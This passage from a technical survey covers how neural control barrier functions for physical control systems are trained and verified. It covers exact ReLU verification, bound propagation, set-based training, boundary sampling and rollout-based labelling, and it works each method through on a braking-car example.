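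The gradient jumps where regions meet, and Zhang and colleagues give an example in which every flat piece passes the check but the function still fails. The system is $\dot x_1 = x_1 + u$, $\dot x_2 = -x_1 + 5x_2$, with no limit on $u$, and the candidate is $h = 1 - |x_1| - |x_2|$, whose safe set is a diamond. On each side of the diamond, some control keeps $h$ from falling. At the top corner, $(0,1)$, $x_2$ rises at rate 5 whatever the control is, so the state leaves the safe set. Keeping $h$ from falling requires $u \le -5$ just to the right of the corner, which pushes the state left, and $u \ge 5$ just to the left, which pushes it right.

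At a corner, the verifier therefore searches for a single control that keeps the state in one of the adjoining regions and does not lower $h$ there. The first ReLU barrier for the car passes this test. At 20 m and 10 m/s, full braking takes the car into the slower region, where $h = d - 2v$ and $\dot h = -10 + 10 = 0$. Zhang and colleagues prove that the conditions on pieces and corners are necessary and sufficient, so the conditions themselves do not rule out a valid function.

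To find the relevant regions, they cut the state space into small cubes, bound $h$ on each cube, and keep the cubes where $h$ might be zero. They then list the possible on-off patterns in those cubes and use linear programs to discard the ones the boundary misses. This listing takes most of the computing time. In an example where one spacecraft approaches another, with six state variables, three control inputs and a network with three layers of 32 neurons, the boundary crossed 207,405 regions. The whole check took 3.9 hours, 87% of it spent finding regions.

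The method also separates faults in the barrier function from faults in a particular controller. On a drone-steering problem, dReal rejected a network because the designer's steering law gave $\dot h = -1.30$ at one state near the boundary. With no steering, $\dot h$ at that state was 0.0095, so a safety filter could have corrected the command. The barrier function itself passed the exact check.

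### Training the network to have fewer pieces

A year later, *SEEV* (Synthesis with Efficient Exact Verification; Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reduced the number of regions and the time needed to find them. It clusters the training points where $h$ is close to zero and adds a loss term that penalises differences between the on-off patterns of points in the same cluster. Neighbouring stretches of the boundary then tend to share a region. Because the patterns are discrete, a steep sigmoid replaces each on-off switch to give the loss a usable gradient.

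For the spacecraft and a network with four layers of eight neurons, the strongest setting cut the number of boundary regions from 6,371 to 627 without shrinking the safe set. With two layers of 16 neurons, an unregularised network had so many boundary regions that verification timed out, and the same setting reduced the number to 13,930.

Fewer pieces can mean a smaller safe set. In the car's ReLU barrier, each segment has to be steep enough for its highest speed, so wide segments require more distance than the car needs. With three segments, the barrier requires 28 m at 12 m/s, where the car needs 14.4 m. With thirty segments, each 1 m/s wide and just steep enough for its top speed, it would require 15.6 m. In the SEEV experiments, this reduction in the safe set was small. On the drone problem, the regularised safe sets covered between 94% and 106% as much of the permitted region as the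 unregularised ones.

SEEV also finds regions without gridding the state space. It draws a line from a safe sample to an unsafe one, finds a region where $h$ crosses zero on that line, and then flips one neuron at a time to reach the neighbouring regions. It keeps the neighbours that the boundary crosses and repeats the search from them until it finds no new ones. In each region it runs quick sufficient tests first and solves the full nonlinear problem only where they fail. On the spacecraft, with a network of four layers of eight neurons, SEEV took 60 seconds and the 2023 method took 299. On a two-variable system, with two layers of 512 neurons, SEEV took 3.3 seconds and the 2023 method took 631.

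Zhang and colleagues put SEEV inside a CEGIS loop whose training data still include points sampled from the failure set. They left exact verification for activations other than ReLU as an open problem. Later work mostly bounds the function over sets of states instead of listing every region.

### Bounding a whole box of states

The verifier α,β-CROWN comes from research on certifying neural networks in general. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply it to control. Given a function $F$ and a box of inputs, the verifier tries to prove that $F > 0$ everywhere in the box.

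The verifier replaces each nonlinear step with a pair of straight lines, one above and one below. For example, if a ReLU's input lies between −1 and 3, its output is at most $\tfrac34(z+1)$ and at least $az$ for any $a$ between 0 and 1. Working backwards from the output and substituting these lines at each layer gives a single affine function, $a^\top x + b$, that lies below $F$ on the whole box. Its minimum over the box is at a corner and takes one line of arithmetic to find. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as one gradient step. If the minimum is positive, the proof for that box is complete. Otherwise, the verifier splits the box and tries again, because the lines fit better on smaller boxes. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

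For a CBF with controls limited to a polytope $U$, the condition to prove at every state in the box is

$$h(x) < 0 \quad\text{or}\quad \max_{u\,\in\,\text{corners of }U}\big[\nabla h\cdot(f+gu)\big] + \alpha h(x) \ge 0 .$$

Checking the corners of $U$ is enough because the rate of change of $h$ is linear in $u$. For the car, the only corners are no braking and full braking.

For the car's three-piece barrier with $\alpha = 1$, the neuron for $[v-10]_+$ switches on inside the box with $d$ between 20 and 40 m and $v$ between 5 and 15 m/s, so $h$ may fall by either 2 or 4 per m/s of speed. Simple interval arithmetic, which is cruder than the lines, shows that under full braking the rate of change of $h$ is at least $-15 + 2\cdot5 = -5$. The lowest value of $h$ in the box is −20, so the lower bound on the total is −25. Neither alternative holds for the whole box, because this bound is negative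 and $h$ reaches 30 in the opposite corner. After a split at 10 m/s, the slope is fixed at 2 in the slower half, so the rate of change under full braking is at least $-10+10 = 0$, and $h$ is at least $20-20 = 0$. This proves the slower half, and only the faster half needs more splitting.

This approach handles tanh, sines, products and the other operations in Li and colleagues' list as well as ReLU, and it computes the gradient $\nabla h$ in the same calculation. The number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of state variables, and a run that reaches its time limit does not show whether the network is correct.

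The bounds are differentiable in the network's parameters, so training can optimize them directly. Li and colleagues present this certified training, alongside CEGIS, as a way to learn a controller and its certificate together. It may help with stalled loops like those in Preciado's experiments, because a loss computed from the verifier's bound stays positive until the verifier would accept the network.

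### Loss on sets instead of points

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea further by dropping the separate verifier. It trains barrier certificates for systems with no control input. Every term in the loss is a bound over a whole set of states, so a loss of zero proves that the certificate is valid.

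The program represents sets as zonotopes, the shapes produced by applying a linear map to a high-dimensional cube. Linear layers map one zonotope exactly to another, and for nonlinear layers the program computes a slightly larger zonotope that contains the true result. Each training step has four parts.

1. Push the failure set $X_F$ through the network to get an upper bound $\overline h(X_F)$.
2. Push the starting set $X_0$ through to get a lower bound $\underline h(X_0)$.
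3. Split the state space repeatedly and discard every piece in which $h$ provably has no zero. The remaining pieces, $Z_1, Z_2, \dots$, cover the boundary.
4. On each $Z_i$, enclose the gradient of $h$ and the dynamics, and multiply them to get a lower bound on $\dot h$.

In the sign convention used here, the loss is

$$L = \big[\overline h(X_F)+\varepsilon\big]_+ + \big[-\underline h(X_0)\big]_+ + \sum_i \big[\varepsilon - \underline{\dot h}(Z_i)\big]_+ .$$

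If $L = 0$, all three barrier conditions hold at every state they apply to. For the car, suppose the failure set is the box with $d$ between −10 and 0 m and $v$ between 1 and 30 m/s. The three-piece function has its maximum over the box at $d = 0$ and $v = 1$, where it equals −2. The function is therefore at most −2 at every state in the box, a region for which a grid would have used thousands of unsafe examples.

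Kranzlmüller and colleagues ran 13 benchmarks with two to nine state variables, ten times each, and every run ended with a proof. Average times ranged from 0.5 to 19 seconds. Their training took 1.0 second on average on the eighth-order linear system from Peruffo and colleagues' benchmarks, whereas Fossil took 47.7 seconds and succeeded in 80% of its runs. Fossil was faster on four of the 13 systems, including one where it took 0.1 seconds compared with 19, although Kranzlmüller and colleagues describe it as consistently slower.

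The success rate also depends on the network and splitting scheme used for each benchmark. On the four-variable linear system, a network with only a linear layer succeeded every time, while deeper networks succeeded in 30% to 90% of runs. On a two-variable system with exponential terms, the linear network never succeeded, and the best combination in that comparison reached 90%. An engineer with a new system would have to find the right combination by trial and error.

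The computation in a training step grows in proportion to the number of boundary pieces. Kranzlmüller and colleagues call the complexity polynomial, which is true for a given number of pieces, but that number can grow quickly. Halving a nine-dimensional box along every axis gives 512 smaller boxes, and halving each of those the same way gives 262,144, before any are discarded.

### Finding regions of violations

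A single counterexample shows little about how far the violation extends, and retraining on it may fix that point but leave nearby points wrong. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) address this in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* by estimating the whole region where the current function $h$ fails. Their system runs in discrete time under a fixed backup controller, and they model its dynamics with a ReLU network trained on sampled data. A state is a violation if $h \ge 0$ there and either the state is in the failure set or $h$ is negative at the next step.

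The program samples states, tests each one, and trains an ensemble of decision trees to separate violations from the rest. Each tree divides the state space into boxes. The program keeps the boxes that the trees consistently classify as violating, aiming to cover a chosen share of the violating volume with high confidence. It then draws points uniformly from these boxes, so that they cover the whole estimated violating region, discards any that are not real violations, and retrains the network on the remaining points. If too few remain, it searches for more near violations it has already found.

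The proof does not use the boxes. After a set number of rounds without a violation, the program calls a mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver, which treats each neuron's on-off state as a binary variable and covers all combinations. The solver either certifies the function or returns a counterexample, in which case training resumes.

The baseline method finds violations by gradient search and uses the same solver. The table gives averages over three runs. The certified share is the percentage of feasible states that lie inside the certified set. A state is feasible if the backup controller, starting from it, avoids failure for 100 steps. Clement and colleagues estimated the certified share from 100,000 random states.

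| Task | State variables | Certified share, gradient search | Certified share, regions | Total time, gradient search (s) | Total time, regions (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 | 108 |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 | 1,287 |
| Small racing car | 4 | none | 61.6% | timed out | 1,729 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 | 1,970 |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 | 1,732 |

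Retraining on whole regions is clearly faster than gradient search, though the gradient-search times varied widely between runs. It produces a clearly larger set only for the robot arm. On the pendulum, unicycle and cart-pole, the differences in size are about as small as the variation between runs, and on the cart-pole the region-based set is slightly smaller. Clement and colleagues attribute this to the cart-pole's curved boundaries, which axis-aligned boxes fit poorly. Gradient search failed outright only on the racing car.

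A separate experiment replaced the boxes with uniform random sampling and kept everything else the same. On the pendulum, training took an average of 1,934 iterations with random sampling and 1,563 with the boxes. On the robot arm, random sampling had produced no certificate after 5,000 iterations, while the boxes led to one after about 2,100. This is good evidence that where to sample matters more as state variables are added, although the experiment covered only two systems.

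The proof applies to the learned model of the dynamics, and Clement and colleagues' safety theorem assumes that this model is exact on the certified set. Their racing-car simulation departed from the verified model. It added a steering delay and sensing errors, and the free space on either side of the car, which the model holds constant, changed as the car drove. With the safety filter, the car completed all five runs without a collision. Under the backup controller alone, which is the controller the proof covers, it crashed in four of five. The filtered car also had a path planner and an emergency-braking rule, so its collision-free runs are evidence for the whole system more than for the certificate.

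### Solving for the barrier and checking its facets

In *ReLU Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Control*, Samanipour and Poonawala (2026) avoid gradient training of the barrier. They fix a feedback controller and approximate the resulting system by one that is affine on each cell of a partition, with a bounded error term. The barrier is also affine on each cell, $h = s\cdot x + t$, and a linear program chooses $s$ and $t$.

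Within a cell, the derivative condition is then affine in the state, so its lowest value is at one of the cell's vertices, and checking the vertices covers every state in the cell. For a general neural network, no finite sample of states does this. The program requires $h$ to be negative at vertices on the edge of the domain and encourages it to be positive at as many interior vertices as possible. If the constraints at the edge cannot all hold, the method divides the cells further and solves the program again.

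The linear program needs a fixed $\alpha$ in the derivative condition, and the safe set depends on that value. Samanipour and Poonawala solve the program for several values of $\alpha$ and take the maximum of the resulting functions. The safe set of this maximum is the union of the individual safe sets. A trajectory that starts in the union starts in at least one of the original sets and stays there, so the union is also invariant and at least as large as the largest single set.

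The steps above prove safety only for the approximate system. To extend the proof to the real nonlinear dynamics, the verifier checks that each flat facet of the boundary has a control within the limits that satisfies the barrier condition. When a facet fails, the method increases the error term near it and solves the linear program again, without relearning the dynamics. Samanipour and Poonawala apply the method to a pendulum and a cart-pole with limited inputs and obtain larger certified sets than with a single linear $\alpha$.

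### How large the verified systems are

The largest verified cases in these papers are as follows. The last two times include training.

| Work | System | State variables | Control | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (2023) | Spacecraft, three layers of 32 neurons | 6 | three inputs | 3.9 hours |
| Zhang and colleagues (SEEV) | Spacecraft, four layers of 8 neurons | 6 | three inputs | 60 s |
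| Zhang and colleagues (SEEV) | Eighth-order linear system, four layers of 16 neurons | 8 | none | 22 s |
| Kranzlmüller and colleagues | Nine-variable nonlinear system | 9 | none | 1.1 s |
| Clement and colleagues | Robot arm, two layers of 32 neurons | 6 | fixed controller | 29 minutes |

Some of these problems are easier than their number of state variables suggests. On the nine-variable system, Fossil's first candidate passed in all ten runs, so ordinary point sampling was enough. The spacecraft and robot arm models both have linear dynamics. The largest system that combines control with nonlinear dynamics is the cart-pole, with four variables. Solvers can now handle networks of useful size, but there is still little evidence that they can do so for complicated controlled machines.

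### The failure set still has to be stated

Methods that use sets instead of points still need a failure set, though they use it differently. Without its failure-set term, Kranzlmüller and colleagues' loss would be zero for a constant function such as $h = 1$. The point-based loss can also be zero for such a function when there are no unsafe examples, but in Kranzlmüller and colleagues' method the zero would count as a proof. If no state counted as a failure in Clement and colleagues' method, the same function would have no violations and the MILP solver would certify it at once. Samanipour and Poonawala exclude this function by requiring $h$ to be negative at the edge of the domain, which in effect treats the edge as forbidden.

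With set-based training, an engineer can specify the failure set with a formula such as $d \le 0$ instead of sampling it. This does not help with tasks like avoiding tailgating, where the failure set is hard to write down.

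## Searching for violations along the boundary without a proof

Among the verified systems so far, the largest that combined control with nonlinear dynamics had four state variables. In *Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions*, Liu, Liu and Dolan (2022) wanted a CBF for a system with ten. A proof at that size would take too much computation to finish, so they gave up formal guarantees and searched the boundary for violations instead. Forward invariance depends only on the boundary, so if the derivative condition holds there, errors in $h$ further inside cannot let the system leave the set.

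### Ten state variables and limited thrust

Their system is a quadcopter with a pendulum balanced on top. The state consists of five angles and their rates of change. The controls are the thrust and three torques, limited by what the four rotors can deliver. The quadcopter must not roll over and the pendulum must not tip.

The method needs no unsafe examples, because the specification is part of the function's formula. Let $m(x)$ be a margin that is negative exactly on the failure set. For systems like this one, in which the controls first affect the second derivative of $m$, the function is

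$$h(x) = m(x) + c\,\dot m(x) - \big(N(x) - N(x_e)\big)^2 .$$

$N$ is a neural network, $c$ is a positive number that training also adjusts, and $x_e$ is a state the user knows is safe, such as hovering upright. The safe set contains the states where $m$ and $h$ are both non-negative. The squared term can only lower $h$, so the network can remove states from the set but cannot add failure states to it. The squared term is zero at $x_e$, which keeps the set from becoming empty.

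For the braking car, $m = d$ and $\dot m = -v$. With $c = 0.5$ and no network, $h = d - 0.5v$, which is a time-gap rule that fails at high speed. The network can fix this if the squared term equals $(v-2.5)^2/10$ above 2.5 m/s and zero at lower speeds. Full braking then keeps $h$ from falling anywhere on the boundary. At 12 m/s, the corrected function requires 15.0 m, slightly more than the 14.4 m the car needs.

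Liu and colleagues call a boundary state saturated if $h$ falls there under every allowed control. Checking the corners of $U$ is again enough, so the severity of the violation is easy to compute:

$$s(x) = -\max_{u\,\in\,\text{corners of }U} \dot h(x,u).$$

Training alternates between a critic, which looks for boundary states with large $s$, and a learner, which changes the function to reduce $s$ at those states.

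1. The critic collects 500 boundary points, half of them new and half left over from the previous round.
2. It moves each point 20 steps in the direction that increases $s$. It removes the part of each step that points off the boundary, and afterwards pulls the point back onto the boundary by gradient descent.
3. The learner takes the worst of these points and adjusts the parameters to lower $s$ there, giving the most weight to the most severe violations.

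Training required many points per round. With only one, it never finished, which Liu and colleagues attribute to repairs at one state causing saturation at another. Batches of 50 or 100 took 1.9 hours, and a batch of 500 took 11 hours because sampling the boundary became the slowest step.

### Drawing points from a boundary with no formula

A grid with ten points per axis over the boundary of a ten-variable system would have about a billion points. The critic instead uses a sampler from *Sampling Hypersurfaces through Diffusion* (Narayanan and Niyogi, 2008). It picks a random point inside the set and makes a small Gaussian jump from it. If the jump ends outside the set, the segment between the two points crosses the boundary, and the crossing point becomes a sample. When the jumps are short enough that the boundary looks flat at their scale, the chance of crossing a patch is proportional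 to its area, so the samples are close to uniform.

Liu and colleagues state that the number of membership tests, which check whether a point is inside the set, depends only on how sharply the boundary curves and how close to uniform the samples must be, not on the number of state variables.

In a ball of radius $R$ in $n$ dimensions, for example, the chance that a jump crosses the surface stays about the same as $n$ grows, because two effects cancel. About $n\delta/R$ of the ball's volume lies within a small distance $\delta$ of the surface, so a random interior point is more likely to be near the boundary in higher dimensions. But a jump in many dimensions also moves further sideways along the curved surface, and the sampler has to shorten its jumps roughly in proportion to $1/n$ to keep the samples uniform.

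This argument covers the crossing step but not the computation needed to find a random point inside the set first. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, the learned sets filled less than 0.02% of the domain, so picking states at random would take over 5,000 tests on average to find each interior point. Better algorithms exist for sets with regular shapes, but they still require more computation as the dimension grows.

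### What the volume term prevents

If the loss contained only $s$, the learner could reduce it by shrinking the set to a small region around $x_e$, where the controls are easily strong enough. Liu and colleagues therefore add a term that samples 250 states and pushes those near the boundary further inside. The learned set filled 0.0057% of the domain without this term and 0.019% with the largest weight they tried, at a similar training loss. On a test problem with two state variables, where they could compute the largest possible safe set, the learned set reached 95% of its size.

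They compared the quadcopter's function with a hand-designed CBF, whose parameters they also optimised, and with model predictive control (MPC), which plans a new safe trajectory at every step. The runs used three different controllers to generate the commands before filtering.

| Method | Boundary states without saturation | Runs that stayed in the safe set | Volume of the set, relative to the learned one |
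|---|---|---|---|
| Learned CBF | 99.0% | 99.0–99.6% | 1 |
| Hand-designed CBF | 78.7% | 78.7–80.3% | 54 |
| MPC | not measured | 99.1–99.5% | 0.08 |

The hand-designed set is far larger than the learned set, but it restricts angular speed too little and so includes states from which the quadcopter cannot recover. The learned set is not the largest possible, since the MPC set extends beyond it in one two-dimensional slice.

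These results also assume an accurate model. When the quadcopter's real moments of inertia were twice the assumed ones, 89% of runs stayed in the set, and at five times only 53% did. (A run that leaves the set has not necessarily dropped the pendulum.)

### Why gradient search stalls, and a way round it

Another search method starts inside the set and follows the gradient towards a violation, shortening any step that would leave the set. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, found that this method gets stuck. They work in discrete time with a fixed controller, so a violation is a state with $h(x) \ge 0$ whose next state, $x^+$, has $h(x^+) < 0$.

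For the braking car with the faulty candidate $h = d - v$, full braking and steps of 0.1 seconds give $h(x^+) = d - 1.1v + 0.5$, so the violations on the boundary are the states faster than 5 m/s. A search that starts at 4 m and 2 m/s moves towards shorter distances and higher speeds, and reaches the boundary at about 3 m and 3 m/s. There is no violation there, and any further step in the same direction leaves the set, so the step length shrinks towards zero. Over a short time step, $x$ and $x^+$ are nearly the same state, so $h(x)$ and $h(x^+)$ have nearly the same gradient (less than 3° apart in this example). The search therefore heads almost straight out of the set, while the violations are further along the boundary.

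Yang and colleagues' boundary-guided backtracking turns the search as well as shortening it. Let $g$ be the unit vector that lowers $h(x^+)$ fastest, and let $b$ be a unit vector perpendicular to $g$ that leans back into the set. After $k$ failed attempts, the program tries the step

$$0.8^k\,\big(0.5^k g + (1-0.5^k)\,b\big),$$

multiplied by a fixed step size. Because $b$ is perpendicular to $g$, every such mixture still lowers $h(x^+)$ to first order. For the car, $b$ points towards longer distances and higher speeds. From a point on the boundary, the fifth reduction gives a step that stays inside the set and is still about a third of the original length, so the search can travel along the boundary towards 5 m/s.

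Retraining on the violations found this way also shrank the set, sometimes until it was empty. Yang and colleagues warn that trying to fix this by pushing random states into the set can bring in unsafe ones. They add only states that the specification permits, that lie just outside the set, and from which the system enters the set at the next step. If the current set is already invariant, adding such a state keeps it invariant.

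### Accepting a boundary with leaks

In *Quantifying Safety of Learning-based Self-Driving Control Using Almost-Barrier Functions*, Qin, Weng and Gao (2022) allowed the derivative condition to fail on part of the boundary and measured how large that part was. An almost-barrier function satisfies the condition on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the boundary's area. They trained such functions for a car that follows a path under a neural controller, using a simple kinematic model, a model with tyre slip, and the racing simulator TORCS, which they treated as a black box.

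The safe examples are states that the trained controller visited. To get unsafe examples, the program draws random states, discards any whose nearest neighbours are mostly safe, and labels the rest unsafe. This surrounds the visited region with points labelled unsafe and requires no crashes. But the labels reflect distance from the data rather than danger, so a safe state far from anything the controller visited is wrongly labelled unsafe.

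On the model with tyre slip, the first trained function violated the conditions on more than half of its boundary. Qin and colleagues then collected violating states near the boundary, relabelled them by the same vote among neighbours, and retrained the function. They repeated this until new samples no longer reduced the violations.

| Simulator | Retraining rounds | Boundary certified at the end |
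|---|---|---|
| Kinematic | 50 | 99.05% |
| Tyre slip | 440 | 86.4% |
| TORCS | 587 | 91.14% |

The improvement on the tyre-slip model is good evidence that points placed around safe data don't reliably show where the boundary is until someone checks the dynamics there. But "certified" means less here than in the verification papers, because the program rigorously bounds the network's gradient over each grid cell but only estimates the car's dynamics from sampled transitions. In the last two simulators, the function also takes only the distance and angle errors as inputs, and the program fills in the rest of the state from the nearest recorded state.

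We can't infer the share of unsafe drives from a leak covering 13.6% of the boundary's area, because a controller might steer every drive towards the leak or none of them. Qin and colleagues instead use the leak's location. Their monitor works out which states could reach an uncertified part of the boundary within 50 time steps and alerts a human driver before the car gets there.

### Trajectories that barely avoid failure

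All these searches start from a learned boundary, which may be in the wrong place. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (Dallas, Lew and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates boundary points from the equations of motion.

Let $m(x)$ again be the safety margin, and consider a trajectory that touches the edge of the permitted region, $m = 0$, at time $T$ and then stays in the region. When it touches the edge, it must be moving parallel to it, because otherwise it would go straight through. Pontryagin's principle, a standard result in optimal control, describes the path up to that moment. It attaches to each state a vector $p$, which here measures how much a small change in the current state would change the final margin. The trajectory has to satisfy

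$$
\begin{aligned}
&\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u, \qquad \dot p = -\big(\nabla f(x) + \nabla g(x)u\big)^{\top} p, \qquad u = \arg\max_{w\in U}\ p^\top g(x)w,\\
&m(x_T) = 0, \qquad p_T = \nabla m(x_T), \qquad p_T^\top \dot x_T = 0 .
\end{aligned}
$$

The control is the one that raises the final margin the most. The program uses gradient descent to find end points that satisfy the second line, then integrates the first line backwards in time and saves the states along the way.

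For the braking car, $m = d$ and $\dot m = -v$, so the end point is $d = 0$ and $v = 0$, where the car stops just at the wall. The best control before that is full braking, so $t$ seconds earlier the car has $v = 5t$ and $d = 2.5t^2$, which is the true boundary, $d = v^2/10$. At $t = 2.4$, the car is 14.4 m from the wall and moving at 12 m/s. This calculation requires no simulated crashes or labels.

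The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so on a more complicated system some of the computed trajectories may not lie on the boundary. For instance, a trajectory might have crossed the edge earlier. The method also needs known dynamics and a smooth edge.

Dallas and colleagues tested it on a racing car with eight state variables and an oval track with edges 3 m either side of the centre line. They trained a network to satisfy the differential equation for the smallest future safety margin. Of the training samples, 40% came from inside the permitted region and 60% from near its boundary. They generated the boundary samples either from Pontryagin's conditions or by uniform sampling, and shifted them sideways at random by up to 10 cm so that some fell on each side of the boundary. Each result is an average over four training runs.

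| Network and training | Failure rate, uniform | Failure rate, Pontryagin | Overlap with reference set, uniform | Overlap with reference set, Pontryagin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, 30,000 epochs | 66% | 30% | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Three layers, 30,000 epochs | 50% | 45% | 0.51 | 0.60 |

Overlap is the volume the two sets share divided by the total volume they cover. In the example that Dallas and colleagues plot, uniform sampling gave a safe set that was too large, which is more dangerous than one that is too small. Pontryagin sampling's advantage shrinks with more training. After 70,000 epochs, the three-layer networks overlapped the reference by 0.72 and 0.75, and with enough training the failure rate fell to 8%. Pontryagin sampling still did better at longer prediction horizons, with failure rates of 16% against 35% at 4.5 seconds and 36% against 47% at 6 seconds.

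I would read these results mainly as evidence of faster learning.

The reference set comes from a larger network that Dallas and colleagues trained in the same framework for 300,000 epochs, so the overlap would not reveal any error common to both networks.

They also tested a trained filter in a real car while a human driver tried to race around the oval. The filter took about 3 milliseconds per decision. It changed the steering by up to 0.6 radians and slowed the car from 13.5 to 9.7 m/s before the turns, and the car stayed on the track. In a simulation of one turn, the driver's unfiltered commands took the car off the track. They didn't test a filter trained on uniform samples in the car, so the test supports the filter more than the sampling method.

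### Re-simulating the doubtful states

Pontryagin's conditions are of little use for a robot arm pushing through crowded bottles, because contact between many objects is too hard to write as smooth equations. *Learning to Nudge* (Jin, Shinde et al., 2026) instead uses a physics simulator to correct the boundary. The robot may touch the bottles but must not tip any of them by more than 15°. The network computes a value for each bottle from the robot's position and the bottle's recent motion, and $h$ for the whole scene is the smallest of these values.

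The first training data came from a simple controller that steps back whenever a bottle tilts too far. The data included few examples near the boundary, and the resulting function was so conservative that the robot often froze. Jin and colleagues then improved the function in four steps.

1. Select recorded states where $|h|$ is below a small threshold.
2. Restart the simulator from each one, with all the bottles in place.
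3. Apply the control that gives the highest value of $h$, for up to four steps.
4. Relabel the states according to what happened in the simulator, and retrain.

They repeated this for 47 batches. Restricting the selection to states on one side of the boundary changes how cautious the function becomes.

Training used scenes with four bottles. The tests, all in simulation, used up to 40, with 100 runs for each number of bottles. With the larger of two robustness margins, the robot tipped no bottle too far in scenes of 4 or 10. There were violations in scenes of 20 and 40, but they were small. The maximum tilt in the failed runs averaged 17.7° and 18.9°, compared with 68° and 46° when the robot pushed straight towards its goal.

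Four steps may be too few to reveal a later collision. A car 10 m from the wall at 12 m/s would survive four steps of 0.1 seconds under full braking, and a program that checked only those steps would label it safe. The risk is probably smaller for bottles that a robot pushes a centimetre at a time, since they build up little momentum. The labels also depend on the function under repair, because it is used to select the "safest" control. If that selection is poor, a state that another control could have saved gets a false-unsafe label.

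### When the search finds nothing

The main objection to searching without a proof is that the search can miss violations. Yang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence, because they run a complete verifier whenever their search stops finding violations. The function passed the first check on five of their nine tasks. On the other four, the verifier found violations that the search had missed, and on a six-variable robot arm this happened 14 times before the function passed. Liu and colleagues also ran a longer search after training and found a boundary state where $h$ falls at a rate of 15.2 even under the best control, although 99% of sampled boundary states had no saturation.

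Searching near a wrong boundary can also miss errors far from it. Suppose the braking car's candidate is $h = d$ and the program re-simulates only states with $|h| \le 1$. Then every state it checks is within a metre of the wall. The doomed car at 10 m has $h = 10$, so the program does not check it until retraining has moved the boundary close to it. Similarly, a sampler that starts from random interior points rarely visits a small, separate pocket of states that the function wrongly classifies as safe.

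Liu and colleagues accept the first limitation so that they can handle ten state variables, and use thousands of simulated runs to measure the remaining violations. Yang and colleagues use the search to remove most violations with little computation before running the verifier, but this works only for systems small enough to verify. Dallas and colleagues best address the second limitation, because their boundary samples do not depend on the network's current errors. However, the network still has to fit those samples and generalise between them, and even the lowest failure rate they report, 8%, is far too high for a filter that has to work every time.

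## Labelling states as unsafe by simulating what happens next

If a program takes its unsafe examples only from the failure set and labels every other state safe, it gives a false-safe label to every state from which a collision is already unavoidable. For the braking car, these states make up about 30% of the region considered earlier. The share was smaller when Vamsi and colleagues sampled 12,000 states around an obstacle for a small racing car. They found 8.6% inside the obstacle and another 2.4% outside it from which the car could no longer avoid a collision, so only about a fifth of the unsafe states were outside the failure set. Correct labels for those states still matter most to a safety filter, because it has to act before the car enters them.

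The alternative is to simulate the system from a given state under a controller and label that state by how close the system comes to failure.

### The worst margin along a rollout

Let $m(x)$ again be the safety margin, negative exactly on the failure set, and let $\pi$ be a policy, meaning a fixed rule that picks a control for each state. So and colleagues define the policy value function as the smallest margin the system ever reaches under that policy:

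$$V^\pi(x_0) = \inf_{t \ge 0} m(x_t).$$

They prove in two steps that this function is a CBF. The starting state is part of the rollout, so $V^\pi \le m$, which makes $V^\pi$ negative on the whole failure set. As the system moves along, the past drops out of the infimum, which can only raise it, so $V^\pi$ never falls while $\pi$ is in control. The control that $\pi$ picks therefore satisfies the derivative condition wherever $V^\pi \ge 0$. (At kinks in $V^\pi$ the proof relies on a generalised notion of gradient.)

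Ames and colleagues had built barriers from a well-chosen evasive manoeuvre. This result applies to any controller, although a poor one gives a small safe set. A filter built on $V^\pi$ then keeps the system in that set regardless of the commands another controller sends.

Nobody can simulate forever, so training uses a recursion. If a rollout stops at time $T$,

$$V^\pi(x_0) = \min\Big\{\min_{0\le t\le T} m(x_t),\; V^\pi(x_T)\Big\}.$$

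For each rollout, the program stores the first state, the smallest margin and the last state. It then trains a network to match the right-hand side, using the network's current estimate of $V^\pi(x_T)$. This requires no list of safe or unsafe states.

A constant function can satisfy the recursion too. If $V$ equals some number below every margin, both sides agree everywhere, and every state counts as unsafe. So and colleagues avoid this by discounting:

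$$V^\pi_\lambda(x_0) = \inf_{t\ge0}\Big\{\int_0^t \lambda e^{-\lambda s}\, m(x_s)\,ds + e^{-\lambda t} m(x_t)\Big\}.$$

Discounting mixes margins from earlier in the rollout into the value, so a constant function no longer fits. The value follows the original definition at $\lambda = 0$ and is just the present margin for very large $\lambda$. The discounted function does not satisfy the derivative condition in general, so training starts with a positive $\lambda$ and lowers it to zero.

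In 2023 this let them train barriers for systems far larger than any verifier could handle. The largest system was an F-16 jet with 16 state variables and three controls, which has to stay within a range of altitudes while a hostile controller commands it to dive into the ground. In the two-dimensional slice they plot, their filter kept the jet safe when starting from a much larger region than the baselines did. They did not run a verifier and do not claim a guarantee.

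So and colleagues also use the resulting filter as a new policy, compute its value function, and repeat. In one simulation, two quadcopters had to stay within communication range of each other and avoid a faster obstacle. The starting policy flew in a circle and ignored both constraints. After two rounds, the share of unsafe starting states was close to zero, 90% lower than for the next best method. They argue that a round never makes the safe set smaller, and they observed in experiments that it grows quickly.

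### Two wrong labels for the braking car

A car at distance $d = 10$ m from a wall and speed $v = 8$ m/s needs 6.4 m to stop under full braking, so it is safe. A policy that brakes at half strength needs 12.8 m and hits the wall. The policy's value function, $V = d - v^2/5$, is −2.8 at this state, so a rollout under the policy gives a false-unsafe label. Among the safe states with $d$ up to 100 m and $v$ up to 30 m/s, the policy's rollouts mislabel about 29%.

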